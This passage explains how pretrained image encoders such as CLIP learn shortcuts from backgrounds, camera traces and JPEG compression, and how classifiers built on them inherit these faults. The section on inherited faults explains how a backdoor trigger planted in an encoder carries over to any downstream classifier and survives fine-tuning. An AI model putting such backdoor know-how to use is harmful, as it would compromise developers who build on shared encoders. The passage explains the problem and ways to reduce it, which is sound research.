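*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports part of this objection. All the CLIP models tested on CounterAnimal had gaps of more than five percentage points, but two of them still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points even with a method that isolates the object from its background. Something other than the background, perhaps the animal's pose or size, must have made those pictures harder to classify.

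Neither result shows that CLIP ignores backgrounds. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. Some classes lost more than 50 points, while others lost almost nothing. The editing may explain some of the drop, because the edited images were compared with the original photographs. Waterbirds offers a cleaner comparison because every image is a bird pasted onto a background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land.

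*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class name had two meanings or a picture contained misleading text.

### Which camera took the picture

Pretrained encoders pick up some cues that people cannot see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 pretrained encoders without changing them. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to predict how each picture was taken or processed, and hid the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could not rely on its subject. With every CLIP-style encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

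This information affected which images the encoders treated as similar. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture to search for the other. Encoders did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder's success rate fell from almost perfect to below 85% in this case. CLIP-style models were the most sensitive.

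In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (August 2026) traced this sensitivity to the training data. Across about 40 million captioned web pictures with recorded camera settings, the settings varied with the subject. Photographs of football, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A model can therefore use traces of the camera settings to help predict the caption.

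To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class, and trained a ResNet-50 on versions in which different shares of the pictures followed the assignment. As the share rose, the network's predictions depended more on compression, and at high shares its accuracy on the original test pictures fell. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes.

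They did the same with camera settings, training CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures. The association between settings and subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Models trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by a change of camera and the least accurate at recognising objects.

These results complicate the idea that early layers filter out protective noise. In the networks Stojnić and colleagues examined, the first two blocks already contained much information about compression, and a network trained on ordinary ImageNet discarded some of it only in later blocks. Early layers evidently let some faint patterns through, so they may filter out only some kinds of noise.

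Training a ResNet-50 with colour changes, blurring and greyscale reduced the effect of camera type on image search from 3.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on sketches of the same objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. However, sensitivity to faint traces also helps a model recognise computer-generated pictures.

### How classifiers inherit faults

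A developer who builds a classifier on a frozen encoder trains only a new last layer. If e(x) is the encoder's embedding of image x and W is the new layer's weight matrix, the classifier picks the class with the largest value in We(x), so it can use only what the embedding contains.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that moves every picture with the trigger close to one embedding v. A new classifier with weights W then computes roughly Wv for all of these pictures and gives them the same label. This happens for any W, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the developer will build. Choosing the label is harder, because it depends on W. The attacker could tie the trigger to captions about basketballs and expect a classifier with a "basketball" class to assign that label. In Carlini and Terzis's backdoored CLIP models, the embeddings of triggered pictures were close but not identical,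 so a real backdoor may work less reliably than this example suggests.

The developer's own data would probably not reveal a backdoor in the encoder, because none of the pictures would contain the trigger. Fine-tuning the whole encoder may not remove it. In *CleanCLIP*'s experiments, the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs. The public OpenCLIP model responds to a birthday-cake pattern, and a classifier built on it could inherit that response.

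A natural shortcut is easier to correct if the encoder keeps it separate from the core feature. Suppose the core feature c and the background s are each +1 or −1, and c always matches the label while s matches it half the time. If the embedding contains c and s as separate numbers, a last layer trained on balanced data can give s zero weight and reach 100% accuracy. If the embedding contains only their sum, that sum is 0 for the half of images where c and s disagree, and the last layer can do no better than chance on them. Accuracy then can't exceed 75%, however much balanced data the developer has. Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that ImageNet networks keep birds and backgrounds largely separate.

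*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) finds such shortcuts by comparing a classifier's last-layer weights with word embeddings. Some of these shortcuts survived fine-tuning of the whole network and also misled other pretrained networks, lowering accuracy on the ImageNet classes tested by up to 95%. Switching to another encoder may therefore not help if both learned from similar data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that they tended to depend on spurious cues for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

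The last layer can also introduce faults. In the same study, fitting a new last layer to ImageNet on top of a fixed CLIP encoder made the model significantly less robust. The loss of robustness therefore came from how the new layer used the encoder's features.

Classifiers built on a pretrained encoder can also inherit fixes made to it. Stojnić and colleagues added a single linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while keeping each embedding close to the original. The layer also reduced sensitivity to cameras and resizing, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly for most encoders. Anyone who publishes an encoder could include such a layer. It would not necessarily remove a backdoor, because it is trained to hide traces that someone has already identified.
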